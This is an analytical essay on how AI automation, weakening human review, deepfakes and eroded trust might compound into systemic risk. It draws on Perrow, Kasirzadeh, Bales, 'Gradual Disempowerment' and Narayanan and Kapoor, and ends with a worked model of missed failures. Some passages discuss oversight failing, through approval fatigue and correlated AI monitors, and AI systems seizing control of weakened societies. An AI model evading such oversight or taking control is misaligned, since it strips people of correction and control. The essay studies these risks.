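# Can separate AI developments combine into systemic risk? Reasoning, automation, scale and the erosion of trust

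## What the claim says and what it rests on

Some researchers think that several developments in artificial intelligence (AI), each manageable on its own, can make one another worse until they endanger a market, an infrastructure or a whole country. They think this possibility is missed when AI dangers are studied one at a time, as they usually are, whether the mistake is a chatbot's bad medical advice, a faked video of a politician or a program that deletes the wrong database. The developments are AI systems that reason better, AI systems that act with less supervision, and convincing synthetic media, meaning text, images, sound and video that AI produces, including deepfakes, which imitate real people. In their view, these combine because machines do more work than people can check, so errors and fakes get through, and people lose the trust in evidence and institutions that they would need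 to correct the problems.

The claim often circulates in a short form. A typical version appears in *AI Safety Report 2026*, a blog post by the cybersecurity company Carson & SAINT. The company argues that smarter systems bring more automation, that more automation brings scale, and that scale multiplies mistakes and abuse while supervision gets harder and trust erodes. It gives no evidence for any of these links, so the evidence has to come from researchers.

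### The five steps

The argument below is a reconstruction that combines ideas from several authors, who write about subjects as different as office software and the collapse of civilisations. None of them should be held responsible for the whole argument.

1. AI systems reason better, so people hand them more work.
2. Automated work grows in volume and speed until people can no longer check it all.
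3. People check less of it, or check it less closely, or pass the checking to similar AI systems.
4. Failures that nobody caught, together with synthetic media, weaken trust in evidence and institutions.
5. With weaker trust, a society notices and repairs faults more slowly, so steps 2 and 3 continue.

Step 1 need not involve any mistake. It mainly concerns agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval between them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises that users may relax the approvals they require once an agent has shown itself reliable. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a classification of what goes wrong when people work with AI, includes a worse reason for handing over work, the halo effect. People see a system do one task very well and assume that it is good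 at others.

For step 2, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain that a conscientious supervisor of an agent would have to follow its written reasoning, choice of tools, changes of plan and exchanges with other components, all of which arrive faster than anyone can review them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), make an economic version of the argument. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge drive the cost of automating a task down exponentially, while the limits of human time and experience keep the cost of having a person verify the result high. More and more tasks therefore fall into what they call the Runaway Risk Zone, where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm can still profit from using AI there because it keeps the savings while others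 bear much of the hidden damage. Catalini, Hui and Wu also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink, because juniors learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that firms automate.

Step 3 concerns oversight, meaning the checking, stopping and correcting of AI work by people or by other systems acting for them. Oversight can weaken without anyone abolishing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, argues that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome, and that without these approval becomes largely a formality. Mitchell and colleagues add "approval fatigue", in which users who face one permission request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. A second AI system could do the checking instead, but this introduces correlated errors,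 where different systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases and so fail to catch each other's. Catalini and colleagues expect such checks to produce false confidence.

A small feedback loop may form even before public opinion plays a role. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly and the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours agents whose plans are easy to skim, which leaves the next user with even less basis for judging them.

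Steps 4 and 5 move from the workplace to society, and here the literature becomes more speculative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, uses the term "epistemic erosion" for what happens as AI-generated content makes truth harder to tell from fiction. Step 5 rests mostly on one philosopher, Kasirzadeh (2024), whose *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* imagines the world of 2040. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, and markets crash. Efforts to restore order falter because years of deepfakes and disinformation have left people so divided. The story illustrates a mechanism from a wider argument about accumulating harms, in which a society becomes less able to correct itself as disruptions pile up, so that each new one is more likely to reinforce the instability than to resolve it. It is a thought experiment and includes no estimate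 of how likely the mechanism is.

### Where the three developments stand in December 2026

Reasoning has improved most where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. In a summary dated 9 November 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was unsure.

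METR measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a task takes human testers. On its original plot, that length doubled every four months. On 20 November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to a second-hand account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but judgement lags behind. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result at the research group Epoch AI, where none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on tasks from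 its own work. Step 1 requires only that people hand over more work, even if the systems do some of it poorly.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that accessible tools had "substantially lowered the barrier to creating harmful synthetic content at scale". ASIS, an association of security professionals, highlighted this passage in its summary. Carson & SAINT, relaying coverage in *The Guardian*, mention a study cited in the same report in which 77 percent of participants mistook AI-generated text for human writing.

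### From a chain to a system

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system (a market, an infrastructure, a society) fails because its parts affect one another, rather than just one part failing. When an overloaded power grid collapses, for example, a whole region goes dark, including houses where nothing was wrong. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term to finance, where it meant the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), definitions from finance, complexity science and nuclear safety all emphasize scale, meaning that the harm reaches large portions of the system. How far trouble spreads depends on how the parts connect. In an example from Darius and colleagues, a coordinated virus attack could bring down a power network almost at once, whereas a gas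 network under the same attack would still have gas in its pipes.

A cascade is a failure that spreads through a system because each part's failure helps cause the next. For example, when a late train occupies a platform, the train behind it has to wait, and its passengers miss their connections. In a feedback loop, a change has effects that come back to strengthen or weaken it. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the sound and sends it back louder, over and over, until it becomes a shriek. Damping is any response that shrinks a disturbance. If a fishmonger sells bad fish, his customers go elsewhere, and less bad fish gets eaten.

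Darius and colleagues give an AI example in which the outcome depends on damping. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text on the web and also produce text that ends up there, some of it false. As long as people correct the false statements before the next round of training, the quality of the web can hold steady. If developers instead collect the text without checking it, each generation of models is trained on the errors of the last, and both the web and the models get worse.

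Step 5 matters a great deal because it turns a cascade into a loop. Without it, the other four steps run from better reasoning to weaker trust and end there, so the damage could be serious but would be bounded. In a loop, the eventual damage depends on whether damping (regulation, repair, people who stop using a faulty product) is stronger than the loop's reinforcing effect.

### Misuse, accident and structure

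A second distinction concerns who or what causes a harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that analysts had mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, somebody uses the technology unethically, for example by making a deepfake to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Analysts who use these categories consider only the last step before the harm, so they trace it to one culprit, either a bad actor or a careless engineer.

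Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third perspective, which they called structural, on how a technology changes the situation in which people decide and how that situation in turn shapes the technology. Their example, which historians still dispute, is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as intended. As a test, they ask whether the level of risk would change much if a single person had behaved differently. If it would not, they suggest asking what made the situation so dangerous before asking what triggered the harm.

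An event that looks like an accident can have structural causes. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because an oversensitive one would have made the car look bad next to its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

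The five-step claim is mainly structural. Nobody in steps 1 to 3 has to be malicious, and a manager who insists on reading every line of an agent's output will probably lose business to one who does not. Misuse and accidents enter at step 4, as deepfakes and undetected failures. Grey and Segerie divide the risks differently, into misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals other than the ones people intended) and systemic risk, and warn that these categories overlap and amplify one another.

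### Perrow's normal accidents

The idea that small faults can combine into a large failure is older than modern AI. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, expanded it into a book, *Normal Accidents*, in 1984, and later summarised it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. Nothing people build is perfect, so every part will fail at some time. How the parts connect matters most, and Perrow classifies systems along two dimensions.

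Perrow classifies systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. In a complex system, the parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A tightly coupled system has no slack, so its steps cannot be delayed and there is only one way to reach the goal. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that in such systems, two or more small failures will sooner or later interact in a way that defeats the safeguards. He calls such an accident "normal" because it is inherent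 in the system's design, even if it is rare.

Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, the fourth was a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings. Pressure rose in one vessel while it fell in the reactor core. The operators were watching the pressure in the vessel, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and over half of the core melted. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, called this "negative synergy". Writers on AI more often call it compounding, meaning that two or more harms together do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

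Operators at a plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977, and an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo proposing that the company alert other plants. The memo circulated within the company, which sent it out only after Three Mile Island. Meanwhile, utilities were filing about 2,000 event reports a year with the regulator, which had no reasonable system for analysing them. So even when people wrote the reports on paper, they produced more than the regulator could review.

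Perrow also insists that system accidents are rare, because they require a precise combination of events. In *Accidents, Normal* he excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez*, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. Supporters of the rival High Reliability Theory put more faith in training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation.

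### Two ways for trust to fail

The operators at Three Mile Island trusted an instrument too much, but Perrow also describes operators trusting instruments too little. Alarms always outnumber real accidents, and dials sometimes give false readings, so operators learn to blame warnings on faulty equipment. People can also trust AI too much or too little, and the five steps involve both mistakes.

Overreliance means accepting AI output with less checking than its error rate calls for. It causes harm at step 3. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* reports that fluent, confident answers encourage overreliance, and users end up approving recommendations without verifying them.

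General distrust belongs to steps 4 and 5. People stop believing sound evidence along with the fakes, which creates what researchers call the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when everybody knows that fakes exist. Distrust can be useful when it is selective. Customers who avoid one bad fishmonger limit the problem, but if they give up on all fishmongers, they ruin the honest ones too. Overtrust and general distrust can also occur in the same person, who may paste an AI system's answer into a report unread and later dismiss a real recording as a deepfake. A survey question about how much that person trusts AI would detect neither failure.

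## The arguments for and against compounding

Philosophers have produced most of the work on step 5, in which a society with weaker trust gets slower at repairing its own faults. They reached it while studying existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Existential catastrophe is far harder to establish than systemic risk, so an argument that fails to establish it can still give a bank regulator good reason to worry. The claim that AI harms make one another worse therefore needs to be tested separately from the claim that nothing stops them before the damage becomes permanent.

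### A build-up instead of a single blow

Most writing on AI and extinction describes one decisive event. In the best-known story, the paperclip maximiser, someone tells a single superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as it can. In pursuit of that one goal, the machine takes over factories and power grids and gets rid of the people who might switch it off.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* sets out an alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken the resilience of whole systems "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much but the total does. The trigger may be modest, because its danger depends on the condition of the world when it occurs.

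She describes how this could happen in four stages borrowed from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system act on one another. The first is a disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads through the connections between parts, much as a small trading error can set off a run of automated responses in a market. Next comes amplification, in which overloaded parts fail and push their load onto others, other AI systems build on the first one's faulty output and enlarge the error, or a feedback loop makes the disturbance bigger. Finally, the system passes some threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that holds under rising pressure and then shatters.

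A hostile superintelligence would go through the same stages, but much faster. It would be the sole source of disturbance, it would reach almost everything at once, and nothing would dampen its effects. In the accumulative version, many AI systems each disturb one part of the economy, politics or the military and reach only some of their neighbours. Damping limits these disturbances at first, though Kasirzadeh expects it to wear out.

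Her 2040 scenario ends with a cyberattack and blackouts on three continents, but most of it describes the years before. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the expected new jobs have appeared. The richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese one, each with its own technology. Criminals break into homes through internet-connected fridges and mirrors, and mass surveillance has become routine in democracies as well as dictatorships.

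There is little point in disputing the 40 percent, since none of this is a forecast. The choice of trigger is a more serious problem. A coordinated attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario cannot separate the effect of the accumulated weakness from that of the attack. A better illustration would start with something that societies routinely survive, such as a regional power cut or a bad quarter for the banks, and explain why they failed to survive it this time.

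### Bales's three claims

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar argument into claims that a critic can attack one at a time. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact, and a threat model is a systematic account of how something could go badly wrong. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, makes three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
2. These harms will interact and compound, which will make things much worse.
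3. The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

He assumes that in the coming decades no single actor will dominate the world, that change will be slow enough for people to keep up, at least with the help of AI tools, and that AI agents will not pursue their goals without limit, as the paperclip maximiser does. These assumptions in effect rule out the usual disaster scenarios, and he asks whether things could still go terribly wrong.

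The first claim is easy to accept. His list of harms includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. To indicate scale, he cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. He grants that, as of early 2025, disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on election results. But a long list of harms does not show that they compound, which would require some of them to make others worse.

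The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Bales gives a few examples of one harm worsening another, such as a cyberattack that makes it harder to keep weapons research secret, but he prefers a more general mechanism. Some harms weaken a society's capacity to respond to problems of any kind, so every other harm does more damage than it otherwise would. He describes four ways this might happen.

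Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract. He draws on Turchin and on Acemoglu and Johnson, who argue in different ways that rising inequality produces people who want to join the elite but cannot, and who then try to overthrow it with support from an alienated public. AI harms could also use up a society's resources. Covid did this in Britain, where the health system had almost no spare capacity at the worst moments, and a long series of disasters can wear people down until they stop trying. The rich could also protect themselves. A family that can pay for a private hospital suffers less when an AI failure shuts the public one, so the people with the most power to fix the problem may be the last to notice it. Finally, disinformation could leave people believing falsehoods and distrusting good sources, so that they cannot agree on what the problem is.

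Only the last of these mechanisms appears in steps 4 and 5. The others do not depend on people doubting videos. A country could understand the facts very well and still lack the money, stability or political will to act on them. Evidence that deepfakes do little damage to public trust would therefore rule out only one of Bales's routes. However, two of the remaining routes depend on AI making inequality much worse, which is itself a large economic prediction.

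Any of these effects could form a loop. In Bales's example, disinformation makes society work less well, which raises unemployment, and unemployment alienates people and so makes them more receptive to disinformation. He adds that such a loop is most worrying when the extra damage shrinks slowly or not at all from one round to the next.

For the third claim he sketches several routes to catastrophe and calls them speculative. Very few people could end up holding power permanently. People could delegate so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody is in control any more. Or AI systems could seize control of a society too disorganised to resist them. This last route connects Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses, since a takeover that would fail against a healthy society might succeed against one weakened by years of accumulated damage.

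Bales claims only that the danger is plausible enough to deserve study, just as NASA engineers study how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. That is a reasonable standard for choosing research topics, but it gives very little guidance on how much to worry, because three claims can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true.

### Loops that need no disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they depend on people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Companies need workers and customers, who mostly get their money by working. In the United States, labour's share of national output has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to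 look after them. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, whose government relies on oil revenue instead of taxes and can therefore ignore its citizens.

Several feedback loops could speed this up. In one, companies that profit from replacing workers spend the profits on lobbying and advertising for more replacement, much as the tobacco industry spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes. In another, employers stop training people for a job that looks likely to disappear, students stop choosing it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. Catalini and colleagues similarly worry that firms will run out of people who can check AI work, but expectations alone can start the shortage described here, before any machine is good enough to do the job. Competition adds pressure throughout, since a company or country that insists on close human supervision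 may fall behind one that does not.

The most original mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that repairing damage in one area can weaken a safeguard in another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This replaces the lost income, but citizens lose some of the leverage they had as taxpayers and come to depend on the government. Similarly, a state that regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI gains power over what they can read and say. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Kasirzadeh and Bales mostly worry that damping will be too weak, whereas this problem arises when damping works as intended.

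Pensioners are an obvious counterexample. Millions of them live on government payments, yet politicians fear them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, and that nobody has seen a modern state that did not need its people. That is a fair answer, but it means that history can neither confirm nor refute their central claim. They say that the importance of this dependence is hard to recognise because we have never seen its absence.

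Their account also differs from Kasirzadeh's in that there may be no visible damage. A government that counted only accidents and attacks would miss the problem, because economic output could grow, crime could fall and elections could go ahead on schedule while people's influence over all of it shrank.

### Could a society recover?

Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has always recovered, so a collapse of this kind is not an existential catastrophe. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation. Covid began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

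The reply shows that harm can now spread further and faster, but not that the damage would be permanent, as her definition requires. Covid is an awkward example because supply chains and economies recovered from it, and the connections that carried the virus also carried vaccines. A stronger reply would be that people rebuilt after earlier collapses with help from regions that had escaped them, and that a worldwide collapse would leave no such region. She does not argue this in detail. Elsewhere she mentions a weaker reading of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe but not necessarily an unrecoverable one. The first objection does not apply to this reading, which is the one that matters for systemic risk.

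The second objection is that the hypothesis is too complicated to use, because nobody could track how thousands of small disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because the world is complicated and the paperclip story is misleadingly simple. She wants monitoring bodies in each sector that share data and watch for critical thresholds, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk.

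This succeeds only in part, because a realistic description may still be useless for prediction. She does not say where the thresholds lie, and she lists computer simulations as work still to be done. Her diagram of the hypothesis shows a jagged line that dips when societies partly recover but trends upwards towards collapse. If a country recovers from a crisis, a reader cannot tell from the diagram whether the danger has passed or only eased for a while. Almost any course of events fits the hypothesis until someone specifies what a real recovery would look like.

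It would be unfair to demand much more of a philosophical paper that introduces an idea. She also says there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. That seems right, although neither has a track record.

### Accidents that lead to repairs

Bales acknowledges that his argument leaves out almost all of AI's benefits. AI might help defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers, or make governments more capable. He also concedes in a footnote that one harm can reduce others, as a dramatic accident might if it led to careful regulation. He sets these possibilities aside because he is studying scenarios in which things go very wrong, where he expects harmful interactions to dominate.

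That is a sensible way to describe a bad scenario, but it doesn't support the claim that harmful interactions will dominate in general. Whether the loop grows or dies out depends on the balance between harm and repair, and Bales chose cases in which harm outweighs repair.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives a better answer. She is responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who sort the ways humanity might survive powerful AI into four "survival stories". In one, technical obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. In another, people ban dangerous AI. The three authors think a serious accident is more likely to bring about such a ban than careful reflection is.

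Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's hypothesis against both stories. A technical limit on how powerful AI can become does not help much if the danger comes from ordinary AI already installed throughout government and business. The accidents that would alert people to the danger may also not happen in time. Her example is the banks before the financial crisis, which held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation. Because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, the system withstood shocks, and no failure alerted regulators to the shared weakness until reserves had fallen too low throughout the system.

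Her point limits what Bales concedes. An accident can prompt a repair only if somebody notices it, and a well-connected system can absorb small failures so smoothly that nobody does. Perrow's nuclear regulator had a different problem, too many reports to handle, but the result was similar. Vredenburgh recommends copying the central banks, which now run stress tests to work out in advance what a sudden shock would do to a bank. She admits that nobody yet has an equivalent for AI's effects on social systems.

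She also has a moral objection to relying on accidents. A regulator who quietly relaxes safety rules in the hope that a disaster will win support for a ban uses the victims as a means to an end. Relaxing the rules only to help the economy avoids this problem, but then the regulator has no reason to expect an accident severe enough to bring about a ban without killing everyone.

### AI as a normal technology

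The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case on the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI will spread gradually through existing institutions, as those technologies did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

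"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slower process by which people and organisations change their habits to use them. That process can take decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and the benefits were hard to find in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

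Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution is needed. It did well in the company's internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was good at predicting cases that doctors had already found.

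If people hand over important work this slowly, they have time to discover such mistakes and add safeguards, which makes step 2 much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. The crash led to new limits on trading, including circuit breakers, which automatically halt a market when prices move too far. Bales mentions this sort of helpful interaction in a footnote.

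The two sides partly agree on step 3. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a person who must approve every action of an AI system will either start approving actions without checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. They conclude that requiring such approval is a poor way to design oversight. Engineers can instead give an agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, audit it at intervals, or build in a switch that stops it when it crosses a safety limit. They can also use a simpler and more reliable system to monitor a more capable one. On this view, whether people stay in control depends much more on how they build and install AI than on how fast they can read its output. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of such control. They think market pressure will mostly encourage it, because badly controlled AI makes too many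 mistakes to be worth buying.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry. Cruise moved faster, had worse safety results and lost its licence. A disabled emergency brake was a factor in the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber car, and Uber later had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the link between safety and success is causal. But the sample is small, and self-driving cars fail on public roads in front of witnesses.

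Narayanan now expects AI to do far more of the work than his critics sometimes suppose. In an abstract for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), he calls the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility "worth taking seriously", though he still expects the effects to unfold gradually. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes an interview in which Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. He thinks people will keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, because they will not trust AI with unknown unknowns. This prediction depends on people staying cautious, and approval fatigue is a reason to doubt that they will.

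Their last argument is for resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They would rather strengthen defences at the point of attack than limit who may have powerful AI. To counter AI-written phishing emails, for example, they want better spam filters, safer browsers and trained staff. They also want early-warning systems, a healthy free press and legal protection for whistleblowers. They argue that restricting access creates its own systemic risk. If everyone depends on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them affects all the products built on it, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows.

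They agree with Kasirzadeh that gradual harms such as inequality, loss of trust and the decline of democracy deserve more attention than a machine takeover, but they think she relies too heavily on attackers, and they blame "the current path of capitalism" instead. They largely accept that AI can make a society's existing weaknesses worse, and judge the resulting risks "unlikely to be existential, but still extremely serious". They leave out military AI, although the military is one of the three areas through which Kasirzadeh expects trouble to spread.

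### Attackers, slow harms and social media

Slow adoption protects people only from AI they adopt themselves. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI and jobs but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational change. They say their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

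A hospital that wants to defend itself with AI has to find the money, choose a product, train its staff and update its old machines, all delays that an attacker avoids. Kapoor and Narayanan name hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk. But a good precedent supports their argument that AI can also help defenders. Programs that search software for security flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders eventually gained a great deal from these tools, partly because they could examine their own systems from the inside. This took a while, and in the early years of internet security, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline.

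Another critical essay, *AI is not normal technology*, grants that the effects of AI may well be gradual at first. But it calls the original essay's reasoning a non sequitur, because the fact that normal technologies spread slowly does not make every slow-spreading technology normal. This criticism is especially strong in the case of compounding, because Kasirzadeh predicts gradual change. Slow adoption counts against her argument only if people use the extra time to fix problems.

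Narayanan and Kapoor give many examples of industries that regulation made safer. Competition once made American meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and garment factories dangerous, until regulation forced companies to bear the cost of their carelessness. They admit that social media went differently. Critics blame recommendation algorithms for all kinds of social ills, companies arguably paid too little attention to safety, and regulators were slow to act. One reason they give is that people can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, whereas researchers still disagree about how social media has affected people.

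This exception may be the essay's best argument for compounding. When several harms combine, each causes part of the damage and none is clearly responsible, so compounding harms should resemble the harms of social media more than those of a car crash. Customers cannot abandon a faulty product, and courts cannot punish its maker, if nobody can identify the product. In most of the successful cases, the victims and the culprits were easy to identify.

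Vredenburgh raises a related problem about regulation. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, a government should not choose a policy with a sufficient chance of very serious harm. The result can depend on whether the government judges decisions one at a time or together, and the principle doesn't specify which. Adding one more AI system to one more benefits office brings a clear gain and almost no danger, so the principle permits it and perhaps even favours it. But all such decisions taken together may carry a serious risk, and the principle would then call for caution. A regulator who handles one sector at a time, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, could make a series of individually sensible decisions and still end up with a fragile system.

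Resilience offers a partial way out, since a country benefits from spare hospital capacity and well-defended power stations whichever decision turns out to be the bad one. But somebody has to pay for it. By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were calling government efforts so far "underwhelming". They blamed decades of accumulated procedures and veto points for slowing the federal government. Bales fears that AI harms will exhaust society's capacity to respond. According to his opponents, that capacity was already poor in the United States before AI could have done much to reduce it.

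The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and decline to give probabilities, while Bales describes one of the bad outcomes without saying how likely it is, so they could both be right. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not oppose every rule aimed at present-day harms. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss each other's work, notes that their argument does not extend to laws against harms such as misinformation and deepfakes.

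### What both sides assume about speed

Bales finished his paper in February 2025, and some of his assumptions have held up better than others. Power still seems to be spread among many governments and companies, as he expected. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2026 that rival states can match the most advanced AI within months, and that freely downloadable models are also only months behind. These short gaps make it hard for one actor to get far ahead, but they also give more people the means to cause harm.

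His assumption about agents also seems to hold, since nobody is known to have deployed anything like the paperclip maximiser. One reason he suggested for expecting this has weakened, though. He thought agents might prove so unreliable that companies would prefer simple tools with a person in charge, but companies have since given agents longer and longer tasks.

Of Bales's assumptions, the one most open to challenge is that people will be able to keep up. Jack Clark (2026) wrote in May, in the newsletter *Import AI 458*, that developers might soon build an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, because each generation of AI would build a better one. But Bales's assumption fails only if change comes so fast that people cannot respond usefully even with the help of AI, for instance if the world transforms itself within weeks, and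 that has not happened.

Narayanan's argument depends on much the same assumption. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because products and habits would still take time to change. He is more guarded in the outline of his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), where he calls the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", although in another heading he says he is not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement. If change did become too fast to follow, slow diffusion would no longer give institutions time to adapt, and Bales's gradual polycrisis would become something closer to a decisive event.

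Bales anticipated that his assumptions might hold for only a few years, but he thought it would still be important to get through those years well. His own account of takeover suggests this is because a country that had already used up its money, patience and trust on earlier AI problems would have little left to defend itself with when the faster period began.

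## What must be true for risks to compound: models and worked examples

Bales and his critics disagree about whether AI will do damage faster than societies can repair it, but neither side puts numbers on the damage or the repair. Small mathematical models help identify which numbers matter, though they can't supply them. The four models below cover reviewers who run out of time, checkers who make the same mistakes, failures that cause other failures, and feedback loops that reinforce each other. The worked examples use invented figures, except where a named source reports a measurement.

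### When the number of reviewers stays the same

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from one automated decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by approving a loan on the basis of wrong data. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm (H) at a given level of automation (A), which runs from 0, where people decide everything, to 1, where the system acts alone. E[S | H] is the average severity (S) of harm when it occurs. The vertical bar means "given".

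Steps 2 and 3 of the compounding argument are about the middle factor. Srivastava and Sah show that if acting on a bad output always does harm, this factor equals the probability that a bad output is acted on. An engineer could therefore measure it, in principle, by timing how long people take to notice a fault and stop the system.

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day and fail at 4 percent of them. The staff review 900 tasks, chosen at random, and catch 80 percent of the failures they see. Of the 40 failures, about 36 are among the reviewed tasks. The staff catch about 29 of these, so about 11 failures get through. A year later the agents fail at only 1 percent of tasks, so the company gives them 10,000 tasks a day, but the same staff can still review only 900.

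| | 1,000 tasks a day | 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, P(F) | 4% | 1% |
| Failures a day | 40 | 100 |
| Share of tasks reviewed | 90% | 9% |
| Share of failures that get through, P(H \| F, A) | 28% | 93% |
| Missed failures a day | 11 | 93 |
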